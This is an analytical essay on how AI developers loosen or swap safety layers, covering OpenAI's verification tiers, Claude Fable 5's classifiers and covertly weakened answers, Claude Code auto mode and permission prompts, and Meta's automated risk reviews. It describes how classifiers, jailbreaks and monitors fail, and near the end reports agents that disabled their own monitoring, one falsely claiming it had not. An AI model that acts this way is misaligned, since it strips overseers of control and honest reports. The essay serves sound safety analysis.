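In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted to use its more advanced models. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* quotes OpenAI's stated reason, that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke the rules. Each organisation had to provide a government-issued ID from one person, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

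OpenAI added this check because of a few unacceptable developers, two years after it had ended app review partly because nearly all apps were acceptable. The two reasons are compatible, and as with false positives, the proportions alone aren't enough to decide whether a check is worthwhile. That also depends on the possible harm, which is greater with more capable models, and on the work involved. Showing an ID once is probably less work than submitting every app for review.

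An ID check doesn't replace the old review, however, because it doesn't show what a customer is building. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it a "baby step" and told IT Brew that criminals can hijack a verified account. OpenAI didn't tell IT Brew which threats prompted the change. It may also have wanted to protect its business. A few months earlier, Bloomberg reported that people believed to be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had extracted large amounts of data through the API.

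The checks have since become stricter. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as of late 2026, some products and models require proof of identity, business records or both, and a person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail verification keep their existing access.

OpenAI examines customers most closely in cybersecurity, where the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how the company later added tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI describes them as follows:

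- **Daybreak Blue** reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply, but need a physical security key as well as an identity check.
- **Daybreak Red** reduces refusals on more models, including the strongest, and adds specialised ones for work such as developing exploits. Only organisations can apply.

OpenAI asks applicants what they intend to do, and warns that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires organisations to pass a business check and then an internal suitability assessment. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced specialised model, needs further approval.

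This brings back human judgment about a customer's purpose, but only for a small group, and it weakens another layer, the model's refusals, for the customers who pass review. The Frontier Model Forum's example of verified medical researchers works this way. If OpenAI later found the review too slow and dropped it, it would also have to restore the refusals to keep the same level of protection.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Ordinary apps with a built-in model are exempt. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) gives no specific reason for the rule, but the rule fits reviewers' main worry in 2020, which was open-ended apps. A service that passes on direct access is about as open-ended as an app can be, and it could make monitoring harder because it sits between OpenAI and the people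 using the model.

### Misuse before and after

OpenAI's published counts can't show whether misuse rose after it removed the waitlist and the review. In March 2022, 21 months after the API's launch, OpenAI reported that it had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3. In October 2025, it said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. The periods are about equally long, but actors and networks are different units, so the smaller number doesn't mean that misuse fell.

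But a network can include many people, and the later figure covers only the cases OpenAI chose to report. By then the company also had far more users, many of them on ChatGPT, which app review had never covered. The count also depends on how well OpenAI detects misuse, so it could rise or fall even if the amount of misuse stayed the same. Attackers also combine services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an influence operator who used more than one company's model, so no single developer's records would contain the whole operation.

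A useful comparison would need the share of apps that broke the rules before and after November 2022, how serious the violations were, and how long they lasted. It would also have to account for the arrival of much more capable models. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but these two counts are not rates. The effect of the removals is therefore unknown. OpenAI may be unable to measure it either, because it stopped collecting descriptions of new apps when it ended registration.

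## Content filters and refusals: loosening one because another has improved

OpenAI justified ending app review partly by saying that its monitoring had improved. Developers often give a similar reason for relaxing a content filter or refusal rule. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the improved safeguard covers the same harms as the one being relaxed. Companies also tend to know much more about the harmless requests they block than about the harm they miss.

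### What a threshold trades

Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold. The table gives illustrative figures for the service in the earlier example, which receives 100,000 harmful attempts and 100 million harmless requests a year.

| Blocks scores above | Harmful attempts missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
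| 0.9 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lets 90,000 more harmless requests past this layer, but also 20,000 more harmful ones. The developer can't reduce both errors at once by moving the threshold. That requires a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose a new classifier misses the same 10,000 harmful attempts but blocks only 10,000 harmless requests. The developer could keep the threshold where it is, which would give users a tenth as many wrongful blocks without reducing safety. It could lower the threshold to catch more attacks. Or it could raise the threshold until the new classifier missed more attacks than the old one did, and still truthfully announce a better filter with fewer false positives. A reader needs both error rates to judge such an announcement.

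Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes the classifiers less likely to miss a dangerous request. It also helps against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the boundary, so with a wide margin the attacker reaches only harmless material. The margin therefore protects against attack even though almost every request blocked within it is harmless.

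Complaints about false positives arrive quickly because blocked users know at once and can post a screenshot. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with nearly all biology questions blocked, the over-blocking became a running joke (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). When a filter prevents harm, there is nothing to report. People who get dangerous help don't report it either, and any harm may come months later with nothing to connect it to the chatbot.

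The complaints may still be valid, and they probably understate the problem, since many people who are blocked just give up or use another product. But a company hears about false positives without trying, while it has to run tests to find the harm its safeguards miss.

### DALL·E 2: faces and the waitlist

DALL·E 2 is an OpenAI system that makes and edits pictures from written descriptions. In its early months, OpenAI blocked users from uploading and editing photographs of real faces because it feared deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. It lifted the ban on 19 September 2022. In an email to users, OpenAI mentioned people who missed trying out hairstyles on themselves and a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL·E to help patients visualise results, according to Gizmodo (2022).

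OpenAI said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent images while reducing "false flags". If it achieved both, it must have improved the filters rather than just changed their threshold. It had also developed new techniques for detecting and responding to misuse. Users still needed permission from anyone whose picture they uploaded.

Later that month OpenAI also dropped the waitlist, as it had for GPT-3 the year before. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) again attributes the change to more robust filters and new detection and response techniques.

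The filters covered only part of the harm that the face ban had prevented. The ban had stopped every edit of an uploaded face, but a filter for sexual, political and violent content would let through a picture that humiliated a private person in some other way. The consent rule applied to such pictures, but software can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to the edit. Still, the ban had also stopped the surgeon and everyone editing their own family photos, so accepting some extra risk may have been reasonable.

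The waitlist had protected people by limiting how many users could attempt misuse. A filter that misses a fixed share of attempts lets more through as the number of users grows. By the end of September, DALL·E had more than 1.5 million users. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* notes that an interim assessment in May had found few attempts at misuse. But OpenAI was admitting only about 1,000 users a week that spring, so the finding was weak evidence of how a much larger public would behave.

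OpenAI used much the same improvement to justify loosening restrictions twice within weeks. The waitlist announcement doesn't include a figure for how much harmful content the filters missed, so an outsider can't tell whether they were good enough to make up for both changes.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health. He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious risks and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. The plan included erotica for adults who had verified their age. After people criticised this, Altman said OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

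OpenAI first planned to release the "adult mode" in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 it postponed the release again, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely.

Reports differ on why OpenAI shelved its plans for an erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes opposition inside and outside the company. TechSpot reports that OpenAI wanted to focus on other products. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

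In January 2026, OpenAI did release one of the safeguards that the plan depended on, software that predicts which users are minors. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* reports that some adults complained that it had misclassified them, and that OpenAI let them correct the error through an outside verification company. OpenAI therefore added a new layer but kept the restriction on erotica that it had planned to relax.

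Age prediction would have been only a partial replacement anyway. It can keep explicit material from minors, but it doesn't protect adults from becoming dependent on a chatbot, a risk OpenAI later said it needed to research. Its errors are also hard to judge from complaints, because adults mistaken for teenagers will probably object, while teenagers mistaken for adults probably won't.

### The Raine lawsuit

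A lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had already weakened a different protection by then. Adam Raine, who was 16, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT that included discussions of self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, and their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

The parents later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on self-harm conversations before their son died. They say that the company's early guidelines required the model to refuse such conversations, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to stay in the conversation, help the user feel heard and offer crisis resources. They allege that OpenAI loosened the rules again in February 2025, when it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take care in risky situations.

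OpenAI disputes that it is liable for the death. Its court filing cited misuse of ChatGPT and limits on the company's liability, Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Those arguments don't settle whether the new rules gave less protection.

A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among the similar lawsuits now coordinated in San Francisco Superior Court. Tech Justice Law Project dates the coordination to 3 February 2026. Coordination lets one judge manage related cases together, but it is not a finding that the allegations are true.

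Changing the rule had some merit, because a refusal keeps the model from giving dangerous information but also turns away someone in distress who may have nobody else to talk to. A supportive conversation could help that person more, but it prevents the same harm as a refusal only if the model keeps recognising the danger and responding well through months of chats.

The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the plaintiffs' lawyers, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that self-harm flags on Raine's account increased tenfold and that ChatGPT still did not disengage. If that is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger but no person or system stopped the conversation in response, so the detection did little more than record the danger.

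### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

With Claude Fable 5, the public objected to how a safeguard worked rather than to its removal. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

Fable 5 handled requests about developing leading language models differently. If someone asked for help with, say, the infrastructure for training such a model, it still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful and didn't tell the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

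Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Researchers and developers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Many objected that a user could receive a weakened answer without knowing it. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

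Anthropic apologised the next day and made the limits visible, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that it kept the restriction. Anthropic explains in the revised system card that flagged requests in its apps now go to an Opus model with a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer.

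The change therefore mainly made the safeguard visible, and both versions addressed the same harm. But secrecy had also given some protection. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives. Anthropic gave up that advantage and warned users to expect more wrongful blocks while it refined the classifiers. The visible version is stricter in one way, because Fable 5 now gives no help at all with a flagged request.

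### Loosening Fable 5's other filters

Anthropic loosened its biology classifier that August. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In testing, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Everyday medical questions now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

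The update seems to have made the classifier more accurate, and the new version is meant to cover the same dangerous work as the old one. Anthropic checked that it would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm), but did not report how often the classifier missed such requests before or after the change. The update also narrowed the safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary is now more likely to reach something dangerous.

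The protection also depends on which model answers the blocked requests. At launch this was Opus 4.8, but by August it was Opus 5 for biology requests. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. Even so, each upgrade to the substitute model could make the answers to blocked requests more useful to an attacker, even if the classifier stays the same.

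The cybersecurity filter first became stricter. In June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In response, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

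By September Anthropic had relaxed its approach. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool can expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. This is partly because the safeguards are now more precise, and partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them.

The second reason is that the classifiers are now meant to block less, so that part of the change removes a safeguard. In June, Anthropic listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests its classifiers were supposed to block. Once it allowed requests to find vulnerabilities, blocking one counted as a false positive. A company can reduce its false positives this way without getting better at recognising attacks.

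Narrowing the scope may still have been right. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and Anthropic had found that several weaker models, including competitors', could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. In those instances, blocking Fable 5 prevented little. But a stronger model may find vulnerabilities that the others can't, so the comparison doesn't cover everything Anthropic now allows. The remaining block on writing exploits also does less to stop an attacker who can write one unaided.

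### Filters that became cheaper

A filter is easier to keep when it becomes more accurate and takes less compute to run. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers illustrate this. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two versions of the company's content filter. The first, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but it increased computation by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. The second, from January 2026, increases computation by about 1 per cent and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless questions during a month of real use. At those rates, on a service with 100 million harmless requests a year, the first version would add 380,000 wrongful refusals and the second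 50,000. The comparison is rough, because real traffic changes and Anthropic did not take all the measurements on the same model.

Most of the reduction in compute comes from splitting the work into two stages. A probe of the model's internal activations checks every exchange, which takes little compute. If the probe flags an exchange, a classifier that needs more compute examines both the question and the answer, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. Because a flag from the probe only sends the exchange to the classifier, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low without annoying many users.

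If a two-stage system refuses an exchange only when both stages flag it, a harmful exchange gets through when either stage misses it, so the miss rates roughly add up. The false positive rates multiply, because both stages must wrongly flag a harmless exchange for the system to refuse it. If each stage independently missed 5 per cent of attacks, the system would miss nearly 10 per cent. If either stage could block an exchange alone, the system would miss only 0.25 per cent.

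An engineer who raised the first stage's threshold to save computing time would also weaken the second stage, because fewer attacks would reach it. The change might look minor, since the second stage's compute-intensive classifier would still run and would still score well on the inputs it received.

Anthropic's evidence for this replacement is stronger than OpenAI's was for DALL·E, because Anthropic tested the whole system against attacks rather than relying on the accuracy of its parts. Over 1,700 hours, testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. They found no universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works on many kinds of harmful request), whereas outside testers had found one in the first version. Both versions were built to stop the same kinds of dangerous request, so the results are direct evidence about whether the new one can do what the old one did.

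Greater accuracy can also encourage a developer to use filters more widely, which brings false positives back. Fable 5 came out five months after the second version, with classifiers that covered far more of biology and cybersecurity. At launch, Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent, because it is an upper limit, includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than questions. Still, the filters triggered often enough to cause the complaints. Anthropic has since narrowed the filters but kept them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes strong safeguards in both fields as the reason the company can offer Fable to everyone.

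## Human approval of what AI agents do

Filters and refusals control what a model writes. Agents also run commands and change files, so developers often add another layer, a person who approves each risky step. The best-documented example is the permission prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, but many users switched the prompts off. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing them with a classifier by default.

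### How users turned the prompts off

In its original default mode, Claude Code waits for the user to approve every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's announcement of the classifier, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, calls these settings "purposefully conservative". A shell command might just run a test, but it could also wipe a database that colleagues rely on.

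Users who tired of the prompts could avoid them by approving a type of command in advance, confining the agent to a sandbox, or turning off all prompts with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published that February, shows how habits changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more while it was working. People with around ten sessions did so in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

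These figures could mean that people lose oversight as they come to trust the agent. An approval comes before the action, but an interruption may come too late, since stopping the agent doesn't restore a deleted file. Most interruptions also seem to be about getting the work done. In 32 per cent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include preventing a dangerous action, though some corrections may have done that.

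Anthropic thinks oversight has mostly changed form. In its account, new users check each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupt more often, which they presumably would not do if they had stopped paying attention.

That is plausible, but the rise may have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Part of the rise may also be mechanical, because users with prompts on can stop the agent by declining one, while users with prompts off have to interrupt it. To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group stopped in time, which Anthropic's count of interruptions does not show.

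Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its API. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These estimates came from a Claude model that tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving every step is less practical on long tasks, but they also give an agent more chances to go wrong.

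Anthropic concluded that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from less friction, but its later experiments give the argument some support.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as an option for people who wanted fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users were accepting 93 per cent of prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

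In auto mode, some actions go ahead without a check, including reading and searching files, which changes nothing, and editing files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later. Narrow approval rules the user has already written still apply. Most other actions, including most shell commands and requests to websites, go to the classifier. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to approve almost any command, because such a rule would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier.

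The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve an action. It also doesn't read the files and web pages the agent has opened, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate probe scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

Keeping this information from the classifier reduces the risk that the classifier and the agent will fail together. This was a concern at launch because the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that could also be the agent. But it also removes some useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

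Anthropic supplies more than 20 rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or credentials, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

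Like Anthropic's newer content filter, the classifier works in two stages, and it blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the first stage alone and for the full system:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
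|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the wrongful blocks, but the system then misses about two and a half times as many dangerous actions. The rate of wrongful blocks was measured on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. The miss rate was measured on only 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped, so 17 per cent is about nine misses, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The full system did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, missing 5.7 per cent.

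In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user can answer, the session ends. This limits an agent that keeps attempting harmful actions, but only if the classifier detects them, because missed actions don't count towards either total.

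Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off every prompt, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully checked each action. Auto mode therefore adds a layer for the first group and removes one for the second.

### The change of default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that the change took effect that day. Anthropic later said it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. In the product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode* now describes the classifier as reviewing actions "instead of you". Other companies have built similar systems. The classifier at Cursor, maker of a rival coding tool, blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 per cent of chats in the mode that uses it interrupt the user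 at least once.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that approval prompts no longer did much. Users were approving 97 per cent of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written rules to approve some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This resembles Snook's practical drift, since users had dropped a step that got in their way, but here Anthropic could measure the drift from its own records.

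As with OpenAI's app review, a high approval rate is weak evidence by itself. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, which is a more useful comparison. People seem to exercise judgment when they are asked one substantial question instead of dozens of small ones, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

The new default moved only people who had never chosen a setting to auto mode. Those who had chosen one might see a single invitation to switch, and nothing changed for people who had locked their setting. The automatic change therefore mostly reached people who still had prompts on. People who had deliberately turned prompts off had the most to gain, but they could keep their setting. The overall improvement in safety depends partly on how many of them accepted the invitation, which Anthropic couldn't yet know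 when it announced the change.

In March Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By August auto mode was the default for ordinary work, and Anthropic recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. Anthropic had improved the classifier in the meantime. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks and later retested the system with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the classifier missed 7 per cent of attacks, down from 12 per cent before the improvements. But the improved version missed about 2 per cent of the attacks that the old one had caught.

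### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research company. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

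The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). People also became less careful as they worked. They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier was clearly better than the testers, but the human check would still add protection if it caught commands the classifier missed. The classifier's miss rate was 11.0 per cent and the testers' was 86.4 per cent. If the two failed independently, using both would lower the miss rate to 0.110 × 0.864, or about 9.5 per cent. The testers would then catch about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

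Anthropic measured the overlap between what the classifier blocked and what testers blocked. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
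| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the human check and the classifier would have missed 110 commands, or 10.4 per cent. Without the human check, the miss rate would have been 11.0 per cent, so the check lowered it by about 0.6 percentage points, less than half of what would be expected if the two missed commands independently. Removing the classifier instead would have raised the miss rate to 86.4 per cent.

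The overlap suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise. If the 1,053 trials were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, most of the 116 misses might come from one or two of them, and another set of commands could give a different result.

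A small marginal value might justify an easy check, but this one takes a lot of work. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. At the rates in the study, users would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to catch one dangerous command that the classifier would have let through. That seems excessive for protecting a hobby project, but perhaps not for protecting a hospital's records.

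### How far the testers resemble real users

The testers were probably less careful than someone working on their own project, because a wrong approval couldn't destroy their work or get them into trouble with their employer. But they knew they were taking part in an evaluation, and the commands were "clearly dangerous", so they may have done better than a tired developer faced with subtler commands.

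A bigger difference is that real users know what they asked for and what their systems are for, while a tester given an artificial project knows much less about either. In real sessions, the classifier typically misjudged whether the user had agreed to an action, and the user is the best person to correct that. A developer would know that "clean up" didn't mean deleting a colleague's work. The study may therefore understate what an attentive user adds, although a user who approves prompts without reading them adds nothing.

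Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is closer to ordinary use, but the users had chosen their own modes. People working on important systems may have kept the approval prompts on because mistakes there would do more damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

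In a third test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material they read, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the models resist nearly all such attacks on their own. With all prompts off and no classifier, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models.

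Anthropic's case for the average user is much stronger than OpenAI's was for ending app review, because Anthropic tested both layers on the same dangerous commands and published the overlap. Its case is weakest for a careful user with access to shared systems, and Anthropic still recommends human review in that situation.

### What is lost when nobody is watching

People who approve an agent's actions also produce information about its failures. Anthropic collected its 52 real examples from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode is now the default inside Anthropic too, so employees see fewer prompts and have fewer chances to deny an action. The company can still find failures through outside testers and later reviews. But a denial came from someone who knew the task and noticed the problem before it caused harm, and it didn't depend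 on another automated system to flag the session.

Users may also lose track of what the agent is doing. In February Anthropic defended the decline in approvals partly by pointing to users who watched the agent and interrupted it. In August it promoted auto mode partly by saying that people could leave agents running for hours. One customer, the self-driving company Nuro, has agents work overnight and return finished code for review in the morning. Engineers can still reject bad code, but by then the agent may already have leaked a password or deleted a database. Interruption doesn't replace approval in these sessions, because nobody is there to interrupt.

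When auto mode returns control after repeated blocks, the user has to make a difficult decision with little recent practice. People in the study were more careful when they had seen few prompts, so a rare prompt may well get more attention than the hundredth of the day. But the user also needs to understand what the agent has been doing for the past three hours. The Uber operator in Tempe is a reason for caution, because she had a similar job of stepping in when a usually reliable system failed.

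### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar change to how it approves new products. For years, reviewers assessed whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content, and it couldn't launch without their approval. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments.

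Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then confirms it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team generally decides whether to request a human review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

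Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit those no person assessed. The documents show that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could cut duplicated work as long as people checked the system. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's office in Ireland.

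In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reports that the company said technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports more than 100 cuts. Meta had defended the automation partly by promising that human experts would handle difficult cases, then used the automation to justify employing fewer of the people who might do so. That would be reasonable if the remaining staff could still handle the difficult cases and the audits, but the number of jobs cut doesn't show whether they could.

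In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that by March 2026 AI was doing a first pass in most of the company's risk reviews. Experts check the results for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems, and Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He also describes real advantages of the system, which can find problems while engineers are still writing the code and monitor products after launch. Human reviewers could hardly do all of that with tens of thousands of reviews a year.

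Protti says the results are clear, but he gives no error rates. To judge the change, Meta would need to give the same proposals to the AI system and human reviewers and count the serious risks each missed, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

Reports on Meta's other uses of AI don't answer the question. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes employees who call the shift to AI moderation "a mess", while Meta says its newer systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people. InternetUA's summary of a Reuters investigation (2026) mentions destructive actions by Meta's internal agents and a 40 per cent rise in major technical incidents and possible data leaks. The summary doesn't link the actions or the rise to the product reviews, or show that human approval would have prevented them.

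### Agents that weaken monitoring

People at Anthropic and Meta decided to replace a human check, but in October 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents in which agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring without being asked. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents were doing ordinary technical work and treated routine instructions as permission. One then falsely told the user it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. A layer can now disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, so a company that reviews only its employees' decisions about safeguards could miss the change.

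## Pre-release testing and staged release

Most of the layers described so far act once people are using a system, and each is built to catch something its designers anticipated. A classifier trained to recognise chemical weapons won't detect that a model has begun to flatter people. Testing before release gives developers time to find problems that nobody has built a filter for. Staged rollout limits how many people a problem can affect before someone notices it.

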